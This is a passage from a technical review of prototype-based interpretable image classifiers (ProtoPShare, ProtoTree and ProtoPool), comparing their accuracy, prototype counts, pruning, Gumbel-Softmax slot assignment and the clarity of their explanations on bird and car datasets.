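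Sharing prototypes from the start did worse than merging them with every backbone, by 4 to 8 points using the corrected figure. However, this control is a crude form of sharing. In the preprint, it connects every prototype to every class and trains with cross-entropy alone, without a loss that draws patches towards prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues note that such a model also doesn't explain its predictions clearly, since every prototype belongs to all classes. A design that learns which classes should share a prototype could still do better.

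The conference version drops the small ProtoPNets and instead has a row for ProtoPNets that the original pruning rule reduced to the same size. The preprint had reported that this rule could remove at most about 30% of the prototypes, even with both a higher threshold and more neighbours. The conference version doesn't explain how the rule could now remove up to 80%.

| Dataset and backbone | Final number of prototypes | Original pruning rule | Merging | Advantage of merging |
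|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-34 | 400 | 57.5% | 74.7% | 17.2 points |
| CUB, ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 72.1% | 73.6% | 1.5 points |
| CUB, DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 74.7% | 5.0 points |
| CUB, DenseNet-161 | 600 | 75.1% | 76.5% | 1.4 points |
| Cars, ResNet-34 | 480 | 84.3% | 86.4% | 2.1 points |
| Cars, DenseNet-121 | 980 | 80.3% | 84.8% | 4.5 points |

Merging outperforms deletion in all six cases, but by only about two points or less in three of them. The largest gap is with ResNet-34 on CUB, where deletion leaves an average of two prototypes per species and may leave some species with none. Merging avoids this problem because a species stays connected to a prototype even after its own are removed.

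Two further controls also merge prototypes, but one selects pairs by the distance between the prototype vectors and the other selects them at random. Merging by distance was about as accurate as merging by activations in the first steps but fell behind later. Random merging worked surprisingly well even after half the prototypes had been removed. A ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class evidently has so much redundancy that the choice of pairs hardly matters at first. The data-dependent similarity helps in the later steps, when the harmless merges have run out.

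### Step size and retraining

Rymarczyk and colleagues tried merging 5%, 10% and 15% of the prototypes per step. Smaller steps gave higher accuracy, presumably because the classification layer can adjust more easily to a small change. They expect steps below 5% to improve accuracy further but require more computation, and did not test them. Going from 2,000 prototypes to 400 in 5% steps takes 16 rounds of merging and retraining if the 5% is of the original number, or about 31 if it is of those that remain.

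The choice of which layers to retrain matters more. With ResNet-34 and 400 prototypes, retraining only the classification layer gave 74.7%. Retraining the prototypes as well lowered this to 65.9%, and retraining the whole network lowered it to 63.6%. The order was the same with the other backbones, although with ResNet-152 the first two options differed by only 2 points.

Retraining the backbone and prototypes along with the last layer makes the model worse. This may be because finding the best weights for fixed prototypes is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, whereas a few iterations may be too few to readjust a changed backbone and changed prototypes to each other. Retraining only the last layer also keeps the surviving prototypes exactly where projection put them, so the photographs that illustrate them in explanations remain accurate. Moving the prototypes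 would require projecting them again.

### The accuracy cliff

As merging continued, each model reached a critical step at which its accuracy dropped sharply, and this step was different for each backbone. On ResNet-34, merging worked reasonably well down to 400 prototypes, whereas the results for ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 stop at 1,000. In the conference version, the experiments end at around 300 prototypes because the models had collapsed by then.

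A sharp drop in accuracy is plausible because each step merges the most similar remaining pairs, so later steps have to merge prototypes that respond differently. The procedure also doesn't account for which parts the model needs to tell two species apart. Suppose Henslow's and Lincoln's sparrows each have ten equally weighted prototypes and share all but one, a breast prototype. If the next step merges the two breast prototypes, both species get the same score for every photograph. Retraining can give the two species different weights again, but only on the ten prototypes they now share.

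The size at which a model collapses is hard to predict, so Rymarczyk and colleagues recommend monitoring accuracy on a validation set of photographs used neither for training nor for the final test. The instructions for their code divide CUB only into training and test photographs. If they chose the final numbers of prototypes using test accuracy, the accuracies in the tables are slightly inflated.

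### Altered photographs

Rymarczyk and colleagues developed ProtoPShare partly to improve stability. They argue that ProtoPNet's predictions can be unstable because prototypes for the same part may lie far apart, so a small change to a photograph could move a patch away from the right species' prototype. A smaller model might be unstable for a different reason, since it has fewer other prototypes to rely on when one match fails.

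To test this, they compared a ProtoPShare with 600 prototypes to a ProtoPNet that the original rule had pruned to 1,400, both with a DenseNet-161 backbone. They changed the brightness, contrast, saturation, hue or perspective of every test photograph by increasing amounts and recorded the difference in accuracy.

The preprint describes ProtoPShare as slightly better under strong changes, while the conference version describes the two models as on par. In both accounts, ProtoPShare was no more fragile than the other model, despite having fewer than half as many prototypes. The test provides little evidence that merging makes predictions more stable, and it covers only one backbone and one pair of models.

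Another ProtoPShare experiment took the five parts of each test photograph with the highest activations and measured how often the matching prototype belonged to the correct class. This proportion rose steadily during merging, which the paper interprets as a more effective use of the model's capacity. Part of the rise is automatic, because a prototype shared by seventeen species counts as correct for photographs of any of them, whereas a class-specific prototype counts for only one. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, because merging random pairs did not produce a steady rise.

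### Explanations with shared prototypes

Merging reduces the global size of a model much more than the local size. Suppose that all merges from 2,000 prototypes to 400 take place between different classes and that a class has zero weight for every prototype it doesn't use. The 2,000 positive weights of the original model then remain, but they now belong to 400 prototypes:

| | Before merging | After merging |
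|---|---|---|
| Global size | 2,000 | 400 |
| Prototypes with a weight for the predicted class | 10 | 10 |
| Average number of classes per prototype | 1 | 5 |
| Sparsity | 99.5% | 97.5% |

After merging, inspecting the whole model takes a fifth of the work. But an explanation of why the model classified a bird as a Lincoln's sparrow still includes up to ten prototypes, and fewer only if merging removed duplicates within that species. Merging also reduces sparsity, because each remaining prototype counts toward more classes.

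Merging also changes the content of the explanation. Each surviving prototype keeps the photograph from its original class, so the evidence for a Lincoln's sparrow may include the eye of a Henslow's sparrow. This accurately reflects what the model uses, but because the same eye supports both species, a user has to look at the other prototypes to learn what distinguishes them.

On the other hand, users can see from shared prototypes which classes the model treats as similar, which they can't do with a ProtoPNet. Rymarczyk and colleagues draw this as a graph in which each class is a point and the strength of the line between two classes is the number of prototypes they share. They suggest using such graphs to group classes or to find the parts two classes have in common. On Stanford Cars, the Audi S5 Coupe shares four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan.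 On CUB, Lincoln's sparrow shares three with the Savannah sparrow and none with the prairie warbler.

These examples match what a person would expect, which is some evidence that the merges are sensible. However, the number of shared prototypes can only be compared between pairs of classes in the same model, because it is zero before merging and tends to grow with every step. Prototypes for very general parts also add to the count for many pairs. Seventeen species share the bright-belly prototype, which adds one shared prototype to each of their 136 pairs, although a pale belly is a weak reason to consider two birds alike.

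## ProtoTree: prototypes arranged in a decision tree

ProtoPShare lets two species share a prototype only after training a full ProtoPNet and merging some of its prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduces ProtoTree, which never assigns prototypes to classes. It replaces the classification layer with a binary decision tree of prototypes, and an image's route through the tree depends on which prototypical parts it contains. The trained tree for CUB has about 202 prototypes, a tenth as many as ProtoPNet, and the route to a prediction passes through only about eight of them.

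### Routing a photograph

Each internal node of the tree holds one prototype and has two branches. As in ProtoPNet, the model finds the patch of the photograph that is closest to the prototype. If d is the Euclidean distance between the two, the probability of going right is

exp(−d)

and the probability of going left is 1 − exp(−d). Right therefore means that the part is present, and left that it is absent. The probability of going right is 1 for a perfect match, 0.90 at a distance of 0.1, one half at 0.69 and 0.14 at 2.

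During training, the tree is soft. Every photograph takes both branches at every node, weighted by these probabilities, and so reaches every leaf. The weight of a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a probability distribution over the classes, and the prediction is the weighted average of these distributions.

One of the example paths in the paper leads to the scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings. A red chest and a black wing are present, and a black stripe near the eye is absent. Suppose that a tree had only these three nodes, and that a photograph's distances from the three prototypes were 0.05, 0.1 and 2:

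| Leaf | Path | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tanager | Red chest, black wing, no eye stripe | 0.951 × 0.905 × 0.865 = 0.74 |
| Vermilion flycatcher | Red chest, black wing, eye stripe | 0.951 × 0.905 × 0.135 = 0.12 |
| Summer tanager | Red chest, no black wing | 0.951 × 0.095 = 0.09 |
| Some other bird | No red chest | 0.05 |

If each leaf gives all its probability to one species, the model predicts a scarlet tanager with 74% probability. The red chest and black wing fit the flycatcher equally well here, so only the missing stripe distinguishes the two species.

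### From 511 prototypes to 202

A tree of height h has 2^h leaves and 2^h − 1 prototypes, and the developer has to choose h before training. CUB has 200 species, so h must be at least 8 for each species to have its own leaf. Nauta and colleagues used a height of 9 for CUB, giving 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. For Stanford Cars they used a height of 11, so that model starts with 2,047 prototypes, more than a ProtoPNet has.

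ProtoTree trains its backbone and prototypes with cross-entropy alone, without ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses. It updates the leaves by a separate rule. For each training photograph, it adds to each leaf's score for the correct class the share of that class's predicted probability that came through the leaf. A softmax then exponentiates each leaf's scores and scales them to sum to 1, which gives the leaf's class distribution.

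This rule explains why almost every leaf ends up with either one clear class or a nearly uniform distribution. A leaf with credit for 12 photographs of one species and none of any other gives that species a probability of e¹² / (e¹² + 199), or 99.9%. A leaf without credit gives each of the 200 species a probability of 0.5%.

Leaves of the second kind contribute almost nothing to a prediction, so Nauta and colleagues remove every leaf whose most likely class has a probability of at most 1%. By the same formula, such a leaf has accumulated credit for at most about 0.7 of a photograph of any one species. A node that loses one of its two branches no longer separates images, so they also remove the node and its prototype, and the remaining branch takes its place.

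The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy measured after pruning and projection:

| Height | Prototypes before pruning | CUB: prototypes left | CUB: accuracy | Cars: prototypes left | Cars: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 127.0 | 41.8% | 127.0 | 53.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 200.4 | 81.0% | 195.0 | 85.0% |
| 9 | 511 | 201.6 | 82.2% | 195.2 | 85.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 203.2 | 82.0% | 195.8 | 86.1% |
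| 11 | 2,047 | 207.0 | 82.4% | 195.4 | 86.6% |

At height 7, the tree has fewer leaves than there are classes, and accuracy collapses. From height 8 on, pruning leaves nearly the same number of prototypes regardless of the tree's initial height. Each prototype is an internal node, and a binary tree has one fewer internal node than leaves, so the 201.6 prototypes on CUB correspond to 202.6 leaves, or about one per species. Pruning can hardly go further, since a tree with a leaf for every class needs at least 199 prototypes on CUB and 195 on Cars. The number of prototypes therefore still grows in proportion to the number of classes, as in ProtoPNet, but with about one prototype per class instead of ten.

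Pruning lowered average accuracy on CUB only from 82.21% to 82.19%, without the retraining that ProtoPNet needs after pruning. Projection had just as little effect on accuracy, because the prototypes were already only 0.002 away from their nearest training patch on average. Since a prototype in the tree has no class, its patch can come from any species whose leaf lies below its node.

### Following a single path

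A soft prediction uses every node, so a complete explanation of it would be the whole tree. Nauta and colleagues tested two ways to predict from a single path after training. One picks the leaf with the highest weight. The other, a greedy method, starts at the root and goes right at each node if the probability of doing so is above one half, and left otherwise.

| Prediction | CUB accuracy | Same class as soft | Cars accuracy | Same class as soft |
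|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, all leaves | 82.20% | – | 86.58% | – |
| Leaf with the highest weight | 82.19% | 99.9% | 86.58% | 100% |
| Greedy path | 82.07% | 98.7% | 86.43% | 99.2% |

The greedy path loses about 0.1 points, but it is easier to check because the nodes on it fully determine the prediction. Confirming that a leaf has the highest weight may require looking at the rest of the tree.

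On CUB, the path has 8.3 nodes on average and ranges from 3 to 9. On Cars, it averages 8.6 nodes and ranges from 4 to 11. These averages are close to the minimum. A yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of candidates, so singling out one of 200 equally common species takes at least 7.6 questions on average. Doubling the number of classes adds only one question to each path in a balanced tree, although it doubles the number of prototypes in the model.

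Nauta and colleagues contrast the maximum of 9 with the 2,000 prototypes behind a ProtoPNet prediction, a figure that counts the prototypes of all classes. For the predicted class alone, ProtoPNet has ten, hardly more than 8.3. But those ten explain only that species' score, while a ProtoTree path also explains why the prediction is not one of the other 199 species.

The drawback of a single path is that one wrong turn is enough to reach the wrong leaf. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at each of 8.3 nodes, 82% accuracy would require the right turn 97.6% of the time at each node. But a user can trace an error back to the node where the path went wrong.

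### Accuracy and ensembles

ProtoTree reaches 82.2% accuracy on full CUB photographs with 202 prototypes. Its ResNet-50 backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, which gives it an advantage on birds. On Cars, with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, it reaches 86.6% with 195 prototypes. The paper lists ProtoPNet at 79.2% on CUB and 86.1% on Cars.

Averaging the predictions of several trees raises accuracy considerably:

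| Model | CUB: prototypes | CUB: accuracy | Cars: prototypes | Cars: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 86.6% |
| Three ProtoTrees | 605 | 86.6% | 586 | 90.3% |
| Five ProtoTrees | 1,008 | 87.2% | 977 | 91.5% |
| Three ProtoPNets | 6,000 | 84.8% | 5,880 | 91.4% |

On Cars, three ProtoPNets beat three ProtoTrees by 1.1 points, and five trees are needed to match them. An explanation from five trees has about 42 prototypes on average, more than the limit of 32 concepts recommended by the user study in the first section. The user also has to follow five paths, which may end at different species.

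### The case for a short sequence of questions

Nauta and colleagues compare the tree to the game "Guess Who?", in which a player identifies one of 24 faces by asking yes-or-no questions about their appearance. They argue that people find a sequence of small decisions easier to follow than a long sum of weighted scores. Each question has a branch for "no" as well as "yes", so the absence of a part also helps classify an image. This is partly why the tree needs so few prototypes. The tree also groups similar classes. In the published examples, warblers share one branch and pickup trucks share another.

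It is doubtful that people can follow the sequence of decisions. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoTree on people recruited online. Their tree had 511 nodes, the size before pruning, and it overwhelmed participants in pilot studies. The main study therefore showed participants the model's earlier decisions and had them make only the last two, which meant choosing among four species. They chose correctly 33.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

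In another version, participants looked for the first step on the path that they disagreed with. They were right about whether the prediction was correct 52.8% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. They had trouble with the matches between prototype and photograph, and their own similarity ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's. The tree format did not cause the difficulty, since participants scored 86.5% on questions about a simple decision tree.

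Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that the rectangles *HIVE* used to mark prototypes can cover much more than the region that matched. Better outlines might have helped, but other studies also suggest that the prototypes are unclear. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, found that the first prototypes on a path were barely relevant to the final class. Nauta and colleagues later measured very low purity for ProtoTree, meaning that the patches matching a prototype rarely show the same body part.

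Nauta and colleagues noticed that prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes hard to interpret. They suspect that the binary structure is the cause, because the top node has to divide 200 species into two groups using a single patch, and few body parts separate the species cleanly. Some nodes further down rely on the background. One separates the gray catbird from the black tern by a green leaf, because terns in the training photographs usually appear against sky or water.

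### The dispute over absent parts

The main objection to ProtoTree's design is that a path may consist mostly or entirely of prototypes that the image lacks. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues) gives the example of a bird that the model labels a sparrow because it has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings. Many other birds also lack these features.

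Every tree has exactly one leaf that a photograph reaches by left turns alone, with every prototype on the path absent. In a full tree of height 8, that is one leaf in 256, but 93 of the 256 paths (36%) have more absences than presences. Pruned trees are less regular, so their proportions will differ. To avoid this problem in their examples, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues took classes from the rightmost branch so that most prototypes on the path would be present.

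A missing feature is still good evidence if the bird must belong to one of 200 known species, because it rules out some of them. Rymarczyk and colleagues accept that this reasoning works with few features and categories, but argue that it becomes slow with many categories, because there are then many features to cross off. That is true of a plain list, but less convincing for a balanced tree, where 1,000 classes would need only about ten questions.

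Their other concern, that reasoning from absence makes it easier to misclassify something new, is harder to answer. Suppose a photograph of a chair is at a distance of 5 from every prototype and the leftmost path has eight nodes. The chair goes left with probability 0.993 at each node, so about 95% of its weight reaches the leftmost leaf, and the model predicts that leaf's species with high confidence. PIP-Net counts only the parts that are present, so an image with no known parts scores close to zero for every class, and the model can abstain. Two of ProtoTree's three authors also worked on PIP-Net, so they moved away from negative evidence themselves.

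Part of the disagreement is over the term "negative reasoning", which has no agreed meaning, as Saralajew, Rana and colleagues point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. In ProtoPNet, it refers to negative class weights. In their own model, CBC, it means that a part's absence adds evidence for a class, which is closer to a left turn in ProtoTree. For example, CBC uses the absence of a cardinal's broad beak as evidence for the class "vermilion flycatcher".

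Models without a tree can also rely too heavily on negative evidence. NP-ProtoPNet, a 2021 variant of ProtoPNet, treats positive and negative evidence equally. According to *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024), the model may choose a class mainly because the image clearly doesn't look like the other classes, even if it looks only slightly like the chosen one.

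Saralajew and colleagues also measured how much absent parts contribute to accuracy. They replaced PIP-Net's last layer with their own and reached 87.8% on CUB, compared with 84.3% for PIP-Net. When they allowed only positive evidence, accuracy fell to 28.6%, and they conclude that negative reasoning accounts for the gain. But PIP-Net reaches 84.3% using only positive evidence, so the drop must have another cause as well, probably the requirement that each class's weights sum to 1. The 3.5-point lead over PIP-Net is a more realistic estimate of how much absent parts contribute, though it also includes the effect of a different training loss.

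## ProtoPool: a common pool from which classes choose

ProtoPShare can share prototypes only after a ProtoPNet has been trained, and ProtoTree may justify a prediction with parts that are absent from the image. ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ECCV in 2022, avoids the extra training stage and keeps ProtoPNet's weighted sum of activations. All classes draw on a common pool of prototypes, and the model learns during training which prototypes each class uses. The pool has 202 prototypes for CUB and 195 for Stanford Cars, about as many as a pruned ProtoTree has.

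### Slots

Each class has ten places for prototypes, called slots. A slot is a list of probabilities, one for each prototype in the pool, that add up to 1. If gᵢ is the activation of prototype i in a photograph and qᵢ is the slot's probability for that prototype, the slot's activation is

Σ qᵢ gᵢ

At the start of training, every prototype has a probability of about 0.005 (1 in 202), so the slot's activation is an average over the whole pool. By the end, one prototype should have a probability close to 1, and the slot's activation is then that prototype's activation. The classification layer takes a weighted sum of the slots' activations. The weights start at 1 from each slot to its own class and at 0 to all other classes, whereas ProtoPNet starts the weights to other classes at −0.5.

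The paper's opening example is a pair of yellow birds, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler. Each species has three prototypes of its own, for details of the head and wings, and the two share four related to yellow feathers. ProtoPool therefore needs ten prototypes for the two species, where ProtoPNet would need fourteen.

Classes have to share prototypes because there are 2,000 slots to fill (200 classes with ten slots each) and only 202 prototypes. No term in the training loss rewards sharing. ProtoPool keeps ProtoPNet's separation loss, but a slot of Lincoln's sparrow can choose the eye prototype that Henslow's sparrow already uses, so there is less pressure than in ProtoPNet to push the two eyes apart during training.

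Because classes share prototypes, projection moves each prototype to the nearest training patch from any of the classes that use it, rather than from one fixed class. Projection changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point across five combinations of backbone and dataset.

### How a slot settles on one prototype

Choosing one prototype out of 202 is an all-or-nothing decision. Gradient descent can't learn such a decision directly, since a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the choice as it was. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed a soft choice that hardens gradually. Each option i has a score sᵢ, to which the method adds a random number ηᵢ. It then divides by a temperature τ and applies a softmax:

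yᵢ = exp((sᵢ + ηᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp((sₘ + ηₘ)/τ)

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, and each is computed as −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, each option has the highest score with exactly the probability that a softmax of the original scores assigns it. A high temperature spreads y over many options, and as the temperature approaches zero, all of the weight in y moves to one option. Jang and colleagues note that low temperatures give nearly hard choices but erratic gradients, so they start with a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero.

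ProtoPool uses a variant that appears only in the paper's supplement:

yᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ + ηᵢ) / Σ exp(sₘ/τ + ηₘ)

The temperature no longer divides the noise, so the noise has less effect as the temperature falls. Rymarczyk and colleagues start at a temperature of 1, then use 1/√(34,000 × epoch) up to epoch 30 and 0.001 after that, where an epoch is one pass through the training photographs. The formula already gives a temperature of 0.0054 at epoch 1.

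Take a slot with only four prototypes to choose from. Their scores are 0.03 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.01 for C and 0 for D, and the random numbers happen to be −0.3, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. In real training the scores would also change and every step would draw new random numbers, but holding both fixed isolates the effect of the temperature:

| Epoch | Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
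| Start | 1 | 0.130 | 0.427 | 0.190 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.0054 | 0.637 | 0.334 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.0031 | 0.878 | 0.120 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30 | 0.0010 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

At the start, B ranks first only because its random number was high. As the temperature falls, the small difference in scores outweighs the random numbers, and the slot selects A. With the original formula, B would rank first in this draw at every temperature. Over many draws, A would rank first only about 25% of the time because the four scores are nearly equal, and the slot's selection would keep changing until the scores had moved far apart. With ProtoPool's variant, A ranks first in more than 99.99% of draws at a temperature of 0.001. The selection can therefore vary at random early in training and become stable later.

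Rymarczyk and colleagues also tried the two simpler options. When the assignment stayed soft throughout, the prototypes usually converged to a single point in feature space, even with a stronger separation loss. When it was hard from the beginning, slots could not easily switch to other prototypes. They list the temperature and its schedule among the method's limitations because both require a careful search, whereas Jang and colleagues found that various schedules worked in their own experiments.

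### Keeping the slots of a class apart

Without a further constraint, several of a class's ten slots could settle on the same prototype, much as two of ProtoPNet's tern prototypes landed on the same patch. ProtoPool therefore adds an orthogonality loss:

L = Σ (qᵢ · qⱼ) / (|qᵢ| |qⱼ|)

Here qᵢ and qⱼ are the probability lists of two slots of the same class, and the sum runs over all 45 pairs. Each term is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if both slots hold the same prototype and 0 if they have no prototype in common, so a loss of zero means that no two slots of the class share a prototype.

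The loss also pushes slots to concentrate their probability on fewer prototypes. Two slots that spread their probability evenly over the pool have identical lists and a cosine of 1, so nearly all pairs start with the highest possible penalty. But the loss alone can't make a slot put all its probability on one prototype, because ten slots could each spread theirs over 20 prototypes that no other slot uses and still have a loss of zero.

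The loss compares only slots within the same class, so different classes can share prototypes. It compares the slots' choices of prototypes, not the prototypes themselves. If the pool contains two prototypes of the same black wing, a class can hold both without penalty.

### Focal similarity

ProtoPNet uses the highest similarity over all patches as a prototype's activation. A prototype of blue sky can then be as active as one of a wing stripe, although the sky matches most of the picture. ProtoPool subtracts the average:

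activation = highest similarity − mean similarity

Rymarczyk and colleagues call this focal similarity. In one of their examples, a black-and-white striped wing has a maximum similarity of 6.10 and a mean similarity of 0.52, so its activation is the difference, 5.58.

If a matching patch has a similarity of 4.6 and any other patch 0.5, a stripe that fills one of the 49 patches has an activation of about 4.0, while sky that fills 40 of them has an activation of only 0.75. But the formula doesn't distinguish background from a large, plain part of the bird. A red body that fills 25 patches of a tightly cropped photograph would have an activation of only 2.0, even though red plumage is good evidence for a scarlet tanager.

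Focal similarity also changes what the network learns from each photograph. With the maximum alone, only the most similar patch receives a gradient. The mean depends on every patch, so training can also lower the similarity of the other 48. Over 1,000 images, the distribution of similarity values changed from one peak to two, as one would expect if a prototype either clearly matches a patch or clearly doesn't.

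Focal similarity did not make the model noticeably more accurate. ProtoPool reached 85.5% on CUB and 88.9% on Cars with it, and 85.3% and 88.8% with ProtoPNet's similarity. The argument for focal similarity is that it produces clearer prototypes, and the paper's evidence for this is a survey of how salient people found them.

### Accuracy by backbone

The table compares ProtoPool with the earlier models as Rymarczyk and colleagues list them. The ProtoPNets have between 1,476 and 2,000 prototypes, and those for CUB were pruned by the original rule.

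| Dataset and backbone | ProtoPool | ProtoPShare | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-34 | 80.3% | 74.7% | 79.5% | – |
| CUB, ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 73.6% | 78.6% | – |
| CUB, DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 74.7% | 79.2% | – |
| CUB, DenseNet-161 | 80.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% | – |
| CUB, ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 85.5% | – | – | 82.2% |
| Cars, ResNet-34 | 89.3% | 86.4% | 86.1% | – |
| Cars, ResNet-50 | 88.9% | – | – | 86.6% |
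| Cars, DenseNet-121 | 86.4% | 84.8% | 86.8% | – |

With most backbones, ProtoPool is at least as accurate as a ProtoPNet with seven to ten times as many prototypes. This is a much better tradeoff between accuracy and prototype count than the one from merging prototypes.

The exception is DenseNet-121 on CUB, where ProtoPool is 5.6 points less accurate than ProtoPNet and slightly less accurate than ProtoPShare. This result is only in the supplement. DenseNet-121 also did badly with few prototypes in the ProtoPShare experiments, so it may be hard to train that way.

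ProtoPool's best-known accuracy on CUB, 85.5%, is due largely to its backbone, a ResNet-50 that Rymarczyk and colleagues pretrained on iNaturalist to match ProtoTree. With backbones pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoPool never exceeds 81.5% on CUB, and TesNet, with 2,000 prototypes, is more accurate with every backbone the paper uses to compare them. When Schlinge and colleagues retrained ProtoPool with a different recipe, its accuracy on CUB was only 67.3%.

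Combining ProtoPool models improves accuracy, but the gain soon levels off. On CUB, three models together reach 87.5% and five reach 87.6%, so the last two models add 404 prototypes but only 0.1 percentage points. On Cars, three models reach 91.1% and five reach 91.6%.

### Removing one component at a time

To find out which components matter, Rymarczyk and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 models without them. The versions without Gumbel-Softmax use an ordinary softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.

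| Model | CUB | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Full ProtoPool | 85.5% | 88.9% |
| Without orthogonality loss | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| Without Gumbel-Softmax | 80.3% | 64.5% |
| Without both | 65.1% | 30.8% |

On Cars, the model loses 24 points without Gumbel-Softmax and another 34 if the orthogonality loss is also removed. Soft slots are so harmful because they make classes harder to tell apart. In the extreme case, if every slot of every class spread its probability evenly over the pool, all slots would have the same activation, so all classes would get the same score on any given photograph.

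Each component partly compensates for the absence of the other. On CUB, removing them separately lowers accuracy by 3.1 and 5.2 points, but removing both lowers it by 20.4. On Cars, the separate drops add up to 26.5 points, and the joint drop is 58.1. With either component in place, random noise or an explicit penalty still drives a class's slots apart. According to the supplement, slots become properly hard only with both; otherwise, the assignments look random or tend towards the same prototype in every slot.

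It is less clear why accuracy drops so much more on Cars than on CUB. Rymarczyk and colleagues suggest that car models resemble each other less than bird species do, so blending prototypes helps less. The test procedure may also contribute. During testing, ProtoPool sets every slot probability above 0.5 to 1 and all others to 0. If the ablated models went through the same step, it would have emptied any slot that was still soft, with no probability above 0.5, and some of the lost accuracy would come from this rounding rather than from poor training.

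### The plateau at 200 prototypes and ten slots

Accuracy rises with the size of the pool up to about 200 prototypes and then levels off, on both datasets. It also rises with the number of slots per class and levels off at about ten. Rymarczyk and colleagues see a practical drawback in this, because users willing to accept a larger explanation can't get higher accuracy by enlarging the pool. They have no clear explanation for the plateau but suspect that the prototypes become entangled with one another. As possible remedies, they mention forcing prototypes to be at right angles to one another, as TesNet does, or adding new slots with new pools in stages.

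ProtoTree also levels off at around 200 prototypes, but only because its tree needs a leaf for every species. ProtoPool has no such minimum. With ten slots per class, 13 prototypes can form 286 different sets of ten, enough to give each species its own. ProtoPool's plateau must therefore reflect how much visual variety the model needs, or how well its training method can use a larger pool.

A more important open question is whether the pool must grow with the number of classes. ProtoPool was meant to end the linear growth of ProtoPNet, but CUB and Cars have almost the same number of classes (200 and 196), so a plateau at 200 prototypes could mean either that the required pool size is fixed or that each class needs about one prototype. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) took the second reading and gave ProtoPool 125 prototypes for 120 dog breeds, but did not test that reading.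 If it holds, the pool still grows in proportion to the number of classes, at a tenth of ProtoPNet's rate.

### What the pool does not shrink

ProtoPool has a tenth of ProtoPNet's global size, yet a class still has ten slots to fill. The table assumes that each slot on CUB holds a prototype and that a class has zero weight for all other prototypes:

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in the model | 2,000 | 202 |
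| Prototypes for one class | 10 | 10 |
| Links between prototypes and classes | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Average number of classes per prototype | 1 | 9.9 |
| Share of prototype–class pairs without a link | 99.5% | 95.0% |

Checking every link between a part and a species still involves as many links as before. Explaining a single prediction can still take ten prototypes, as with ProtoPShare.

The paper's sample explanation for a Ford Freestar minivan displays three prototypes that contribute 3.63, 3.21 and 3.09 points, for a total of 9.93. The class score is 21.64, so more than half of it comes from prototypes that the explanation leaves out.

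The count is higher still if it includes evidence for all classes. Nauta and colleagues list ProtoPool's local size as 202 on CUB and 195 on Cars, the entire pool in each case. Schlinge and colleagues, who ignore weak activations, found averages of 168 and 170. So the same explanation has a size of 10, about 170 or about 200, depending on the counting rule.

The explanation for the predicted class can involve more than ten slots, because it should also include any slot of another class that has a negative weight. Rymarczyk and colleagues describe ProtoPool as relying only on positive reasoning, but this depends on the initial weights, and the final round of training can make weights negative. The models that Schlinge and colleagues retrained had about one negative weight for every two positive ones on CUB and one for every nine on Cars. Their training recipe differed from the original, so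 the original models may have fewer negative weights.

### How many classes share a prototype

The slots of each class show which prototypes it uses, so a user can see which classes share a part. For example, one prototype for Cars shows a convex tailgate. Nine car models share it, most of them luxury cars such as a Bentley and a Bugatti, but also a Fiat 500.

To check whether such similarities persist when the model is retrained, Rymarczyk and colleagues plot histograms from five training runs on Cars, showing how many prototypes are used by one class, two classes and so on. The histograms look alike, but they would even if different cars shared prototypes in each run. The supplement has more relevant evidence, a graph for five car models that shows the number of shared prototypes averaged over five runs. They report that the relations were consistent.

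The paper reports an average of 2.73 classes per prototype on Cars, with a margin of 0.51, which is puzzling. The 196 classes have ten slots each, or 1,960 in total. If each class fills its slots with ten different prototypes, the 195 prototypes must serve an average of 10.05 classes each. An average of 2.73 would mean only about 532 links between prototypes and classes, or fewer than three prototypes per class.

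The figure is also hard to reconcile with the sentence before it, where most prototypes serve five classes and some serve more than thirty. If just over half of the 195 prototypes served five classes, they would account for 490 of the 532 links. One prototype with 31 classes would leave 11 links for the other 96, so most of these would serve no class. But in the retrained model of Schlinge and colleagues, all 201 prototypes in the pool for Cars were in use. An average of ten fits better if "most" means only that five is the most common number, since a few prototypes with thirty or more classes can raise the average well above five.

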